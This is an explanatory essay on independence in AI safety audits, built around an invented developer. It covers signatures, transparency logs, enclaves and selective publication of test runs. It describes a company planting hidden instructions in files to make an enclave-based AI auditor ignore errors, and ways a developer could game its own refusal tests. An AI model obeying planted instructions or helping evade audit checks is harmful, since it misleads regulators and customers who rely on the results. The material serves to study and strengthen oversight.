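# Process independence and institutional independence in AI safety audits

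## What "independent" can mean in an AI safety audit

An AI safety audit examines an AI system, or the company that develops or deploys it, to find out whether the system or company meets a stated safety standard or keeps a stated promise. "Independent" can mean two things in such an audit. Engineers may use it to mean process independence, which means that the check runs as a separate program, with its own credentials and cryptographic keys, so that the system under test cannot interfere with it. A check can have process independence no matter who operates the program. Regulators and accountants more often mean institutional independence, which means that the auditor is an organisation the audited company does not own, govern or otherwise control. The strength of institutional independence depends partly on who appoints and pays the auditor.

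An audit can have process independence without institutional independence, or the reverse. A company can build a well-separated checking system and run it itself, while an outside firm can reach its own honest conclusion from files the company handed over. A reader who sees only "independently verified" on a report cannot tell which of these happened.

### Audits, evaluations and assurance claims

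*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how outsiders should examine the leading AI developers, defines "evaluation" as any activity that measures or describes the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that operates it. Sending a model 2,000 test requests and counting the bad answers is an evaluation. An audit is broader, in that a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims to assure others that the organisation's statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. Audits usually include evaluations, and they also include verification, which means checking whether a specific claim is true, such as how much computing power went into training a model.

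The outside world receives an assurance claim, which is a statement that a system or company meets a stated criterion, offered with evidence to people who will rely on it. "Our model refuses at least 95% of the requests in this test set, and here are the results" qualifies, while "Our model is safe" is too vague. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), a page from the US government's telecommunications agency, says the basic question for audits of this kind is whether a system's processes, controls and performance are as claimed. A company that claims very little can pass such an audit easily, which is why Brundage and colleagues want auditors to apply outside standards as well as the company's own statements.

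Most people who rely on these claims cannot check them. Businesses and government agencies use them to decide whether to adopt a system, and many lack the expertise to test one. Insurers need verified information to tell a careful developer from a careless one before they set a premium. Investors, policymakers and ordinary users are in a similar position. Many of these people will see only a summary, since Brundage and colleagues expect the full report to go to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to a regulator, while the public gets a redacted version. Using "independent" loosely widens what Brundage and colleagues, borrowing the term, call the "expectations gap" between what the public believes an audit guarantees and the more limited job that auditors actually do.

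A developer's own staff have the best access to the system, and NTIA expects their self-assessments to be the starting point for many outside audits. But NTIA also warns that companies may judge themselves more leniently than an outsider would, and it cites a comment from the engineering association IEEE that letting developers certify their own software is a clear conflict of interest.

### Digital signatures and signing keys

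Much of the case for process independence depends on digital signatures, which are strings of bits that accompany files. Making one requires two matching numbers: a private key (also called the signing key), which the signer keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US government's technical standard for digital signatures, only someone who possesses the private key can generate a signature, and anyone with the public key can verify it.

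The signer's software runs the file through a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint called a digest, and then uses the private key to turn the digest into a signature. The recipient computes a new digest from the file they received and uses the public key to check that the signature matches it. If anyone has changed even one figure in the file since it was signed, the digest will be different and the check will fail.

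A successful check therefore establishes that the file has not changed and that whoever signed it had the private key, but not who signed it. CISA's *Understanding Digital Signatures*, an explainer from the US cybersecurity agency, describes the usual remedy, in which a trusted third party called a certificate authority confirms a person's or organisation's identity and issues a signed certificate that links a public key to a name. CISA says that proving identity is impossible without some such arrangement. Even a certificate only names the holder of a key. It does not show who gives the holder orders or who else can log in to the machine where the key is stored. NIST warns that a product which conforms to its standard does not guarantee the security of the overall system around it.

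### An invented example

Suppose a developer called Larkfield wants to tell its customers that its new model refuses to help people break into computers. Larkfield builds an evaluator service, a separate program with its own machines and logins. The service sends the model 2,000 requests for help with break-ins, and a grading program counts the refusals. The service then writes a report stating that the model refused 1,940 requests, or 97%. It signs the report with its own key, which neither the model nor its servers can access. Larkfield publishes the report, the signature and the public key.

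However, Larkfield's own staff administer the service. They issued its key, picked the 2,000 requests, and wrote the rule for what counts as a refusal.

Suppose a stranger downloads the report and finds that its signature is valid. The stranger then knows that the report is exactly the one somebody signed, down to the last byte, and that the signer had the service's private key. If Larkfield later changed 1,940 to 1,990, the old signature would no longer match. If Larkfield tried to disown the report, the stranger could show others the signature as evidence, provided that something trustworthy links the key to Larkfield.

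The stranger cannot tell from the signature whether the test ran on separate machines, because a signature made on an employee's laptop looks exactly like one made on a locked-down server. Larkfield would need further evidence to show that, such as attestation from trusted hardware. The stranger also cannot tell whether Larkfield ran the test once or ran it eleven times and published the best result, whether the staff dropped requests that the model handled badly, or whether the model they tested is the one that customers get. An administrator could skip the test, type in 99%, and have the service sign that.

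Even in a well-built system, an operator may be able to rewrite the records. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) describes a commercial ledger in which each record links to the ones before it and the signing keys never leave a dedicated key-management service. This protects the keys from outsiders, but the paper acknowledges that an operator with access to both the database and the signing function could, in principle, rewrite the history and sign it again. A customer who had exported an earlier copy could detect the rewrite, but nothing in the ledger would prevent it. There is little reason to doubt this account, since the vendor is describing a weakness in its own product.

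Records can also mislead when nobody cheats. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) reports measurements from a provider of verification software that took digests of the contents of 3,413 public addresses. The provider had to exclude 82 of them because its tool might have read only part of the content. In 74 of those cases, the reading had stopped at exactly the tool's limit of 8,388,608 bytes. A signature over such a record would be valid, but the record would be evidence about only the beginning of the file. Similarly, if Larkfield's service stopped logging after request 1,500, its signature would still be valid, but the log would omit every later request.

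*Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (Ku and Siddiqui, 2026) proposes a strict rule for a related problem, the later review of decisions made with the help of a model. A reviewer who claims independence must sign with a key that the producer of the decision does not control. Giving the reviewer a different name in the records does not prove that a different party is in charge. Where the same people administer both sides, Ku and Siddiqui argue that the review provides a different, weaker kind of assurance and that its label must disclose this. Under their rule, Larkfield could publish its 97% but could not call it independent. The rule is only a proposal, but its reasoning applies readily to Larkfield.

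### Changing one thing at a time

In the example, the check may or may not run as a separate process, and a separate organisation may or may not conduct it, which gives four cases.

| | Larkfield conducts the check | A separate organisation conducts the check |
|---|---|---|
| **No separate process** | Engineers run the tests inside the system that runs the model and write up the result. | An outside firm forms its opinion from logs that Larkfield's system produced. |
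| **Separate process with its own key** | The evaluator service runs on separate machines, and Larkfield's staff administer it, issue its key and choose the tests. | An outside firm runs tests of its own choosing on machines that it administers, and signs with a key that Larkfield has never held. |

Most people will put more trust in the outside firm's report, even though the firm works only from logs. Suppose the firm is honest and competent and has no other ties to Larkfield. It receives the log of 2,000 requests and answers, counts the refusals, reads a sample to check whether the grading was fair, and confirms the figure of 97%. Nobody at Larkfield can edit its opinion. But if Larkfield ran the test eleven times and handed over one log, the firm will count that log correctly and publish a misleading number in good faith. The firm can sign its report with its own key so that a stranger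 can tell the opinion is the firm's, but the key does not protect the test, which ran entirely within Larkfield's systems.

Brundage and colleagues account for this problem in a scale of four assurance levels, the top two of which they consider not yet feasible. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on information from the company. They can rule out material deception by the company only at the highest level.

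The right-hand column of the table also covers very different relationships. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a study of audit systems in other industries and what they imply for AI, describes an audit in which the audited company selects and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor may look at, and faces few consequences afterwards. According to the study, such an audit "may be functionally indistinguishable from first-party audit", meaning one that the company performs on itself. Moving the evaluator service into a wholly owned subsidiary would achieve even less, because the same people at Larkfield would still be in charge. Ku and Siddiqui likewise say that separate incorporation is not the only test, and ask who controls the administration and the keys.

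### Five classes from a paper on financial protocols

Two properties are enough for most purposes, but a finer list is available from outside AI. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Axient*, writes about how to prove that a transaction on a blockchain-based financial system really went through every stage that its operators say it did. The paper distinguishes five classes of independence and separation, and each has a counterpart at Larkfield:

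- Syntactic independence means different files, data formats or labels. Larkfield saves one result both as a spreadsheet and as a web page.
- Implementation independence means different code or programming languages. Two Larkfield programmers each write a grading program.
- Runtime independence means that separately running components observe or reconstruct the event. Two services each record the model's answers as they arrive.
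- Verifier-process separation means that a distinct process validates the finished package of evidence. A separate Larkfield program reopens the results and checks them.
- Operator independence means that a separately identified person or organisation performs or controls the review, under a declared independence policy. An outside firm takes over the checking.

Nechepurenko writes that "none implies the next" and adds that two processes under one operator establish process separation but not operator independence. This argument rests on definitions, so it needs no experiment. A single arrangement like Larkfield's is enough to show that the first does not imply the second. The argument does not depend on anything specific to finance.

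Nechepurenko also sets out which wording a given body of evidence permits. A company that has kept several linked records of an event may say so, but it may say that independent systems all proved the result only if a further test has shown that the records have separate origins. Nechepurenko applies this rule in the paper's own case study, listing the test of separate origins as not evaluated even though a separate verifier accepted an archive built from 84 pieces of evidence. By the same rule, Larkfield could write that a separate service, run by its own staff, measured 97% refusals on tests that its staff chose, but not that the result was "independently verified".

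Operator independence is close to institutional independence but somewhat looser, since a "separately identified" person could be a colleague from another department if the declared policy allowed it. No class on the list rules out shared mistakes. Two programs in different languages can follow the same faulty specification, and two reviewers can rely on the same checking tool. Nechepurenko concludes that independence is a relation, so it makes little sense to call a check independent without saying what it is independent of.

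### An unsettled vocabulary

Other authors draw the distinctions differently. Ghanem and Al-Bander would grade audits on three axes, one of which is "principal independence", meaning who controls the auditor. Ku and Siddiqui use the terms administrative control and administrative domains. Both pairs describe something close to institutional independence.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) adapts three terms from an IEEE standard to software written by AI agents. In the paper, technical independence means that the checking agent does not share the building agent's conversation, reasoning or files. Incentive independence means that the checker's objective is not tied to the builder's success. Managerial independence means only that the building agent's control loop does not start, configure or stop the checker. This last term is easy to misread as a description of how a company is managed.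 Larkfield's evaluator service could meet the requirement even if one Larkfield manager oversaw both the model and the service.

Even the meaning of "third party" varies between papers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) uses the term only for auditors that the audited organisation has not hired, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits, and calls a hired outsider an "external" auditor. *Outsider Oversight* counts some auditors paid by the audited company as third parties. A firm hired by Larkfield could therefore be a third party under the second paper's usage but not the first's.

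The differences in wording reflect a disagreement about what to require of an audit. Some hold that an audit should include technical proof that the check ran as a separate process, because outsiders can test that proof themselves. Others hold that the audit should come from an organisation that the audited company does not control, because whoever controls a check can influence what it finds. Those who favour grading, including Ghanem and Al-Bander, hold that an audit should report how far it has each kind of independence, because strength in one does not make up for weakness in the other.

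## The case for proving that the audit ran as a separate process

Supporters of technical proof argue that when an auditing firm says a model passed, readers of its report have little but the firm's reputation to go on. Anyone with the right software can check a cryptographic proof, even if they distrust both the developer and the auditor. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of how the two fields can support each other, says such tools can back up claims about trust "without relying solely on reputation".

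Another reason for technical proof is that both sides have secrets to protect. Developers are reluctant to hand over a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, because anyone who copies them has the product. Auditors need to keep their test questions secret because a developer who sees them can train the model to answer them. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes the present choice as one between full disclosure and "trust-me" assertions. Technical proof offers an alternative in which the test runs on a machine that neither side can look into, and only the score comes out.

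*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes further practical advantages. With an ordinary audit report, a customer cannot tell whether the model answering their questions is the one the auditor tested, whereas technical evidence can accompany every reply. This evidence can also catch honest mistakes, such as mixing up two sets of results or deploying the wrong version. It could also move the cost of benchmark-based audits from regulators, who have few resources, to developers.

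These are good arguments, but the proof comes from a chain of separate mechanisms, and at each step somebody could still cheat.

### Credentials, signatures and a public log

The chain begins with separate credentials for the checking program. Whoever issues them can issue a second set, or log in as the checker.

The checker then signs its results. Anyone who has the signing key, including someone who stole a copy, can still sign a false result, or discard an old result and sign a new one.

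An append-only log can expose such a swap, and the best-known design comes from web security. Browsers use certificates to check which key belongs to a website, so a certificate issued to the wrong party lets an impostor pose as a bank. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, 2013; RFC 6962) describes public logs that anyone can monitor for wrongly issued certificates.

These logs use a Merkle tree. The log's software computes a digest of each entry, joins the digests in pairs, computes a digest of each pair, and repeats this until one digest, the root, remains. Changing any entry changes the root. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies the neighbouring digests on the path from that entry to the root, and the reader recomputes the root from the entry and those digests. A log with 1,024 entries needs only ten digests for this. A similar proof shows that today's tree contains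 everything in yesterday's. The operator signs each root together with the tree's size to produce a checkpoint.

One way the log's operator can cheat is to give a submitter a signed receipt for an entry and never add the entry. Under Laurie's design, anyone who has seen the receipt can later demand proof of inclusion, and if the operator doesn't supply it, that is evidence of misbehavior. The operator could also keep two versions of the log, showing one to auditors and the other to the public. Each version would look consistent to the people who saw it. Laurie notes in a draft of the standard's successor that comparing the two versions' roots exposes this.

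A witness is another party that makes that comparison routine. It confirms that each checkpoint extends the previous one and countersigns it. An operator then needs the witness's help to keep two versions, but the operator and witness can still collude to deceive everyone else.

### Attestation and trusted hardware

A log of signed results does not show which program produced them. Attestation is meant to provide that information. The usual vocabulary comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), published by the IETF, which writes the internet's technical standards. A machine called the Attester produces Evidence about itself. A Verifier appraises the Evidence under a policy and issues Attestation Results. A Relying Party, such as a regulator or a customer, uses these results to decide whether to trust the machine.

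Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMee*, a design for more flexible verification software, describe the other roles in the standard. An Endorser supplies endorsements of the hardware, and a Reference Value Provider supplies the values that the Evidence should match. The Verifier and the Relying Party each have an owner who sets the policy. Each role gives its holder an opportunity:

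| Role | Job | How its holder could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed Evidence of which code is running | Defeat the chip's protections so that it signs false Evidence |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware, typically as its manufacturer | Vouch for a chip that will sign anything |
| Reference Value Provider | Supplies the digests of approved software | List a rigged test program as approved |
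| Verifier | Checks the Evidence and signs the result | Report that bad Evidence passed |
| Relying Party | Makes the final decision on trust | Adopt a policy that accepts almost anything, then cite the result to others |

Sadri Sinaki and colleagues set several of these problems aside by assuming that nobody can make the hardware sign false measurements, that no adversary controls the Verifier, and that approved verification code is correct for its platform. These assumptions are ordinary for a security design, but an audit that relies on attestation also depends on them. One company can also hold several roles. If Larkfield, the invented developer, supplied the reference values and ran the Verifier, a good result would show only that Larkfield's machine had run code that Larkfield approved.

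The Attester in these schemes usually runs in a trusted execution environment, often called an enclave. When the enclave starts, the hardware measures the loaded software and signs the measurement with a key that the machine's operator cannot extract. The hardware also encrypts the enclave's memory, so an administrator of the surrounding machine should not be able to read the model or edit the score, though they can still switch the machine off.

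The hardware manufacturer could cheat, and so could a skilled attacker with access to the machine. Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks that use side channels (such as patterns in encrypted memory), malicious interrupts, and tricks that make two memory addresses point to the same place. Attestation identifies the software version, so people can stop accepting a version once they know it is vulnerable, but this does not help with attacks that nobody has found yet.

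Readers also learn little from attestation about code they cannot see. As *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains, a company with proprietary code can use attestation to prove that the code ran correctly, but not that it has any particular property. Larkfield's grading program could count every answer as a refusal, and the enclave's attestation would still be genuine. Publishing the test program solves this problem for that program, but many developers will not publish the rest of their systems.

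### A benchmark inside an enclave

Schnabl and colleagues combined most of these parts in a prototype that tests a language model. They assume that the model's provider will not share its weights, that the auditor will share its test code and questions only with a regulator, and that the cloud computer belongs to somebody whom neither side trusts. The auditor and the regulator agree on the tests beforehand. The protocol then has three steps:

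1. **Preparation.** If the model is too large, an enclave compresses it and signs an attestation that links the digest of the full model to the digest of the compressed one.
2. **Audit.** A fresh enclave generates a key pair and attests to both its public key and its software. After checking this attestation, the provider encrypts the model and the auditor encrypts the tests, so that only the enclave can open them. The enclave runs the tests in a sandbox and releases a single overall score. It publishes an attestation in a transparency log that links the score to the digests of the model, the test code and the questions.
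3. **Use.** An enclave loads the model and stops if its digest does not match the log. A customer sends an encrypted prompt, and the reply comes with an attestation that links the prompt, the reply, the model and its audit score.

The prototype used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves to run Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, compressed to four bits per weight. The team issued 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks, which tested the model's knowledge with multiple-choice questions (MMLU), how well it summarised texts, and how often it produced toxic replies (ToxicChat). They repeated the tests on ordinary processors without an enclave, and on a graphics processor (GPU) with an uncompressed version of the model. Prices and speeds below are per token (a word or part of a word).

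| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The paper reports that the prototype cost 2.2 times as much as an ordinary processor and 21.7 times as much as a GPU. The first figure matches the prices in the table, but the second is the ratio of the cost of an ordinary processor without an enclave to that of the GPU. The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU ($5.80 against $0.12).

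The enclave would cost little for a model this small, roughly $23 if Larkfield's 2,000 requests drew answers of 200 tokens each. Speed is more of a problem, since the same test would take about two and a half days rather than half an hour. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with built-in enclaves could reduce the overhead to about five times, but they have not built that version.

Model size is a more serious limit. At the time of the paper, GPU enclaves could not span several GPUs, so a model that needs more than one would first have to be compressed or cut down. The preparation step proves that the smaller model came from the large one, but not that the two behave alike. In the prototype, the compressed model in the enclave scored 7.5 points lower on MMLU than the uncompressed model on the GPU, a gap the team attributes to numerical precision and the length of text the model could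 take in. A developer of a large model would need separate evidence that the smaller model's safety results also apply to the large one.

Schnabl and colleagues also acknowledge that everyone must trust the hardware vendor, in this case Amazon. They suggest repeating the audit on several vendors' hardware, so that each reader can choose which attestation to believe. But a single broken enclave would then be enough to leak the weights and the test questions.

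Finally, the protocol includes an auditor role but cannot verify who fills it. If Larkfield's own staff wrote the tests and uploaded them under the auditor's name, every digest and signature would still be valid.

### An AI auditor inside an enclave

Besides running benchmarks, an auditor may want to check whether a company's monitoring software does what its safety policy describes, which requires reading the code. Rowstron, of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (a British government research funder), proposes giving that job to a language model inside an enclave.

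The organisation that wants the audit runs a program called the Verifier (a different role from the Verifier in RFC 9334). The Verifier sends questions to the Auditor, an AI agent in the enclave. The audited company runs the Prover, which gives the Auditor the company's private files on request. The Auditor may answer each question only with true, false, unsure or error. Each answer therefore carries at most two bits of information, so a session of 40 questions can reveal at most 80 bits, which is too little to extract a 256-bit key, let alone a model's weights.

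The company must sign a digest of every file before the audit starts, and the Auditor aborts if a file later doesn't match its digest. Both sides also sign a running digest of everything they send each other as they go, so neither can later deny what the Auditor saw.

Rowstron tested the system on the public code behind 21 computer science papers, treating the code as private. The system answered that the code implemented the paper in 18 cases, partially implemented it in two and did not implement it in one. The last three answers looked correct to a human reader. When Rowstron replaced each paper with a randomly chosen wrong one, the system answered no in all 21 cases. The system also correctly reported that its own project's code did not yet have the limits on the number of questions described in an early draft.

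The system was less consistent on vaguer questions, such as whether the code was complete or whether its cryptography was correct. By Rowstron's count, 18 of the 63 answers to such questions (29%) changed when the paper changed, even though the code was the same. A coding tool with full access to the files disagreed with 11 of the system's 105 answers. In one case, the system had accepted a project as complete and tested, but the coding tool found that the project's source files were empty skeletons. Both ran on Google's Gemini models, so the comparison could have missed errors they shared.

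The experiment is therefore fair evidence that an AI auditor can answer plain questions about private code, but it did not test whether the hardware would protect the audit, because the test computer lacked the necessary features and Rowstron emulated both the enclave and the attestation. The Auditor also sent what it read to an outside Gemini model, whose provider could see that material and, in principle, change the answers. In the prototype, the audited company chooses the outside model and supplies the account for it.

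The audited company can also hide instructions to the Auditor in its files, such as a comment telling it to ignore errors. Rowstron accepts that this may work, and relies on the attempt leaving a signed record. That record is of limited use because the detailed log leaves the enclave encrypted, and only the audited company has the key. A suspicious regulator could send further questions designed to uncover the trick, but would need the company's cooperation or a legal order to read the log.

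### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need to trust a hardware vendor. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) lists the three properties such a proof needs: an honest prover can convince an honest verifier of a true statement (completeness), a dishonest prover cannot convince the verifier of a false one (soundness), and the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement (zero knowledge).

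For an audit, the developer would first publish a commitment to the model's weights, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. It would then prove that a model with those weights gets a stated score on a stated test. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system of this type, makes the model's architecture, the test sequences, the commitment and the claimed score public, but keeps the weights and intermediate calculations secret. The developer needs the test questions to compute the proof, so an auditor who wants to keep them from the developer would do better with an enclave.

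Proof systems can now handle larger models, but progress has been slow. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) recounts how early practical systems handled image-recognition networks, including one more than 100 layers deep, before zkLLM became the first to prove the output of a language model with 13 billion parameters. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of methods for governing AI systems in use, found that none of the four vendors it studied sold such proofs. It estimates that, for the largest models, the extra time and computing required are orders of magnitude beyond what is commercially viable.

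That judgement is about producing a proof with every reply to every customer. An audit might need proofs of only a few thousand answers, so a developer might accept far more computation for each one. But if Larkfield proved only the audit answers, it could still serve its customers a different model. Rowstron raises another problem, which faster computers will not solve. These proofs work only for precise mathematical statements, and "the code does what the policy describes" is not one.

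### Ten honest runs, one published result

All of these methods produce evidence about a particular run of a test. They do not show how many other runs there were.

Suppose that Larkfield's model is unsafe, and that the test is noisy enough for an unsafe model to pass 20% of the time. Larkfield runs the test ten times. If the runs are independent, the chance of failing all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so Larkfield has an 89% chance of getting at least one pass to publish. With three runs, it would have a 49% chance. The published result would have a valid signature and a valid attestation, and Larkfield could add a zero-knowledge proof, all without forging anything.

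The runs may not be independent in practice, and a model that fails for the same reason every time gains less from repetition. But some noise is normal. In Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, the same compressed model gave toxic replies in 2.4%, 2.0% and 1.7% of cases on the three set-ups without a GPU, and the team attributes the small differences to random sampling. One of those three runs would have passed a standard that required a rate below 2%.

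Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, a conceptual paper on what the records of AI agents can establish, lists this among the threats to evidence systems, as the selective anchoring of benign records. (Anchoring a record means committing its digest to an outside log or timestamping service.) The remedy is to log every run and to do it before anyone knows the result:

1. Before a run, the checker adds an entry to the log with the digests of the model and the test, and a run number.
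2. A witness outside Larkfield countersigns the new checkpoint.
3. After the run, the checker adds the result, whether it is a pass or a fail, and the witness countersigns again.
4. The published report identifies its place in the log, and readers look up every other run of the same test.

A reader would now see ten runs, with two passes and eight failures on average. A run that started but had no reported result would show up as a gap. The standard could also count only the first registered run, which would cut the unsafe model's chance of passing from 89% to 20%. If it required a pass on all ten, the chance would be about one in ten million.

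The witness has to be outside Larkfield for this to work. A company that controlled both the log and the witness could delete the failures, rebuild the tree, and sign the new root with both keys. With an outside witness, the new root would conflict with checkpoints that the witness had already countersigned.

Larkfield could still run the test without recording it in the log. Brömme proposes measuring coverage as *C* = *M* / *N*, where *N* is the number of events that the log should contain and *M* is the number of those for which it has a validated record. *N* must not come from the log alone, because an unlogged event would then be missing from both numbers. If Larkfield ran ten tests and logged one, coverage calculated from the log alone would be 1/1 instead of 1/10.

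One way to get an outside count is for an outside body to hold the test questions and release them only to an enclave whose start is already in the log. Larkfield could not then run that test off the record. Schnabl and colleagues already have the auditor encrypt the questions for one enclave, so their design could support this rule, although they did not test it for this purpose. Their threat model also excludes attacks that only block communication. Whoever runs the host machine might cut the connection before a bad score gets out, and only the log entry for the start would show that a result was missing.

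Even then, Larkfield could rehearse privately on similar questions of its own. Brömme concludes that counters, outside observers and attestation can raise confidence that a record is complete, but that none can prove that nothing happened outside the system.

### When the log and its witness share an administrator

A witness needs its own signing key, but having one does not make it a separate party. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) presents a prototype that illustrates the difference. The system is for disputes between organisations whose AI agents exchange messages. In the paper's example, a family doctor's agent refers a patient to a consultant, the consultant's agent orders an MRI scan, a laboratory's agent returns the result, and a claim goes to the insurer. The system stores each message in a bundle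 with the sender's signature, proof that the message is in a log, a signed checkpoint, and the witness's countersignature where the policy requires one. A reviewer can check the bundle later without access to any of the original systems.

In tests on synthetic cases, the verifier rejected all 17 faulty cases in the original test suite when every check was switched on. Checking a claim took less than a second, even with a log of 1,200 records, so this kind of evidence requires far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof.

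In further tests, an earlier version of the verifier accepted an insurance claim in all 50 trials where the researchers had substituted a different, genuine scan result from the same case. Alshammari and Bahsi fixed this by having the signed claim identify the exact result it relied on, and the corrected version rejected every such substitution. An audit report must also identify the exact run it describes, because a genuine log entry for another run would also have valid signatures.

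In the prototype, the log and the witness had different keys, but the witness signed inside the same process that kept the log, and the same people administered both. A reviewer would see two valid signatures from two keys and could not tell from them that only one party was involved.

Alshammari and Bahsi say that a valid countersignature shows only that the identified witness key endorsed a checkpoint. They assume that the witness is organisationally independent, and whoever deploys the system must ensure that it is. They also say that the prototype's witness does not check whether a new checkpoint is consistent with earlier ones before signing it, although the reviewer's software can check this separately. They do not claim that the system protects against stolen keys or against collusion among all the parties that produce the evidence. The prototype is therefore good evidence that reviewers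 can check such bundles offline, but it had no outside witness, so it offers no evidence about whether such a witness would catch a dishonest log.

Brömme argues more broadly that evidence is weaker when a system's operation, logs, signing keys and audit are all in one "trust domain", roughly meaning under one authority. A system for gathering evidence should not be under the sole control of the agents it observes. If the auditor's findings pass through the infrastructure it is supposed to assess, a compromised auditor could produce a finding that is well-formed, signed and logged, but wrong. Brömme would therefore give the audit its own keys under separate governance and its own route for collecting records, and have people regularly check samples of its findings against the underlying records. Small teams could approximate this with outside maintainers or observers who have read-only access.

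The paper reports no experiment, and Brömme admits that it does not settle who assesses the assessor. More evidence about the audit process might help, or it might only raise the same question about that evidence. But the argument fits what Alshammari and Bahsi built, where a second key produced another signature but did not involve a second party.

Supporters of technical proof can accept all of this and still argue that it makes tampering harder. Without an enclave or a witnessed log, a single Larkfield administrator could change a score or delete a failed run. With both, the administrator would have to defeat the enclave's hardware protections to change a score, and would need the witness's help to delete a run. If Larkfield also ran the witness, its customers would lose the protection against deleted runs.

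## The case for requiring a separate organisation

Suppose that Larkfield's evaluator service runs in an enclave and runs the test exactly once, and that an outside witness countersigns the log. Supporters of institutional independence would still object, because Larkfield's staff choose which questions the test includes, which products it covers, what counts as a pass and how to describe the result in the report. They can make each choice in the company's favour, and checking the signatures would not reveal it.

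Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* summarises a talk in which Rumman Chowdhury, head of the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, made the same complaint. She said that under the standard practice, "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

### How a true figure can mislead

Suppose 1,800 of Larkfield's 2,000 requests were about minor mischief, such as guessing a flatmate's password, and the other 200 were about breaking into power stations and waterworks. If the model refused all of the minor requests but only 140 of the serious ones, its overall refusal rate would still be 97%, but its refusal rate on the requests that matter most would be 70%.

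The staff might have flattered the model in other ways too:

- They sent each request as a single message, although a real attacker might split the job into many innocent-looking steps.
- They tested the public chatbot, but not the version with fewer safeguards that Larkfield sells to security companies.
- They set the pass mark at 95% and counted any answer that opened with a refusal. If 100 of the 1,940 "refusals" went on to give useful help, a stricter count would be 1,840, or 92%, which is a fail.
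- They headed the report "Resistant to misuse", although the test covered only one kind of misuse.

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction errors" for mistakes of scope, in which an audit correctly assesses the part it examined but misjudges the risk from the company as a whole. A developer usually has many versions of its models, and an audit of the best-behaved one reveals little about the others. The developer may also guard its public product well but leave the storage for its model weights exposed. These errors can happen without bad intent, because it is easy to overlook the greatest dangers when auditing whatever is most visible.

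If Larkfield published the test so that readers could judge these choices, it could train its next model on the published questions, and in subjects such as biological weapons, publishing the questions may itself be dangerous. Somebody therefore has to review the questions on the public's behalf, and it matters who that person works for. Registering the test in advance, which Brundage and colleagues recommend, would stop Larkfield from lowering the pass mark after a bad result, but not from registering a low pass mark to begin with.

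Brundage and colleagues argue that developers have a structural conflict of interest, because the company that decides whether a model is too risky to release also wants to release it quickly. Managers may press safety teams to narrow a test or sign it off early, and members of a close-knit team may keep their doubts to themselves. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about letting manufacturers certify too much of their own work. They also cite tests by the British and American governments' AI institutes as evidence that outsiders help, because these tests found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. The tests show that a second check was useful, but another team inside the company might have found the same problems.

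### Five threats to an auditor's judgement

The code of ethics from IESBA (2025), the international ethics standards board for accountants, divides independence into two parts. Independence of mind means that auditors can reach a conclusion free of influences that compromise their professional judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances that would lead a reasonable and informed third party to conclude that the auditor's integrity, objectivity or scepticism is compromised. This third party is hypothetical, need not be an accountant, and weighs all the relevant facts that the auditor knows or ought to know.

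A Larkfield engineer may have complete independence of mind, but customers cannot check that, so they also need independence in appearance. Someone on Larkfield's payroll can hardly claim it. Conversely, an outside firm can look independent but have grown too fond of its client to ask hard questions.

IESBA sorts the threats to an auditor's judgement into five kinds. Any of the five could arise in Larkfield's evaluator service or at an outside firm.

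| Threat | What it means | In Larkfield's evaluator service | In an outside firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | A financial or other interest sways the auditor | Staff own Larkfield shares, which will rise if the launch goes well | The firm hopes that Larkfield will hire it again |
| Self-review | The auditor relies on earlier work by themselves or a colleague without judging it properly | Staff grade safeguards that they helped to design | The firm advised Larkfield on those safeguards last year |
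| Advocacy | The auditor promotes the client's or employer's position until objectivity suffers | The same staff present the 97% to customers | The firm helps Larkfield argue against a new regulation |
| Familiarity | A long or close relationship makes the auditor too sympathetic | Staff have worked for years beside the people who trained the model | The firm's assessors have spent years in Larkfield's offices |
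| Intimidation | Real or perceived pressure deters the auditor from acting objectively | A manager who wants to launch on Friday decides their promotions | Larkfield threatens to cut off access or to sue |

Self-review is especially hard to avoid inside a company, because IESBA's definition covers earlier judgements by anyone in the same firm or employing organisation. Even if Larkfield gave the audit to an engineer who had never worked on the model, that engineer would still be relying on colleagues' work.

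When a threat is too serious, IESBA requires accountants to eliminate its cause, apply safeguards that reduce it to an acceptable level, or decline the work. Larkfield could try safeguards such as forbidding the service's staff to own shares, having them report to the board rather than the product team, and promising not to dismiss anyone over a bad result. These steps would help with self-interest and intimidation, but Larkfield would enforce them itself and could drop them a week before a launch. On this reasoning, insiders should go on testing the model but decline to give outsiders independent assurance.

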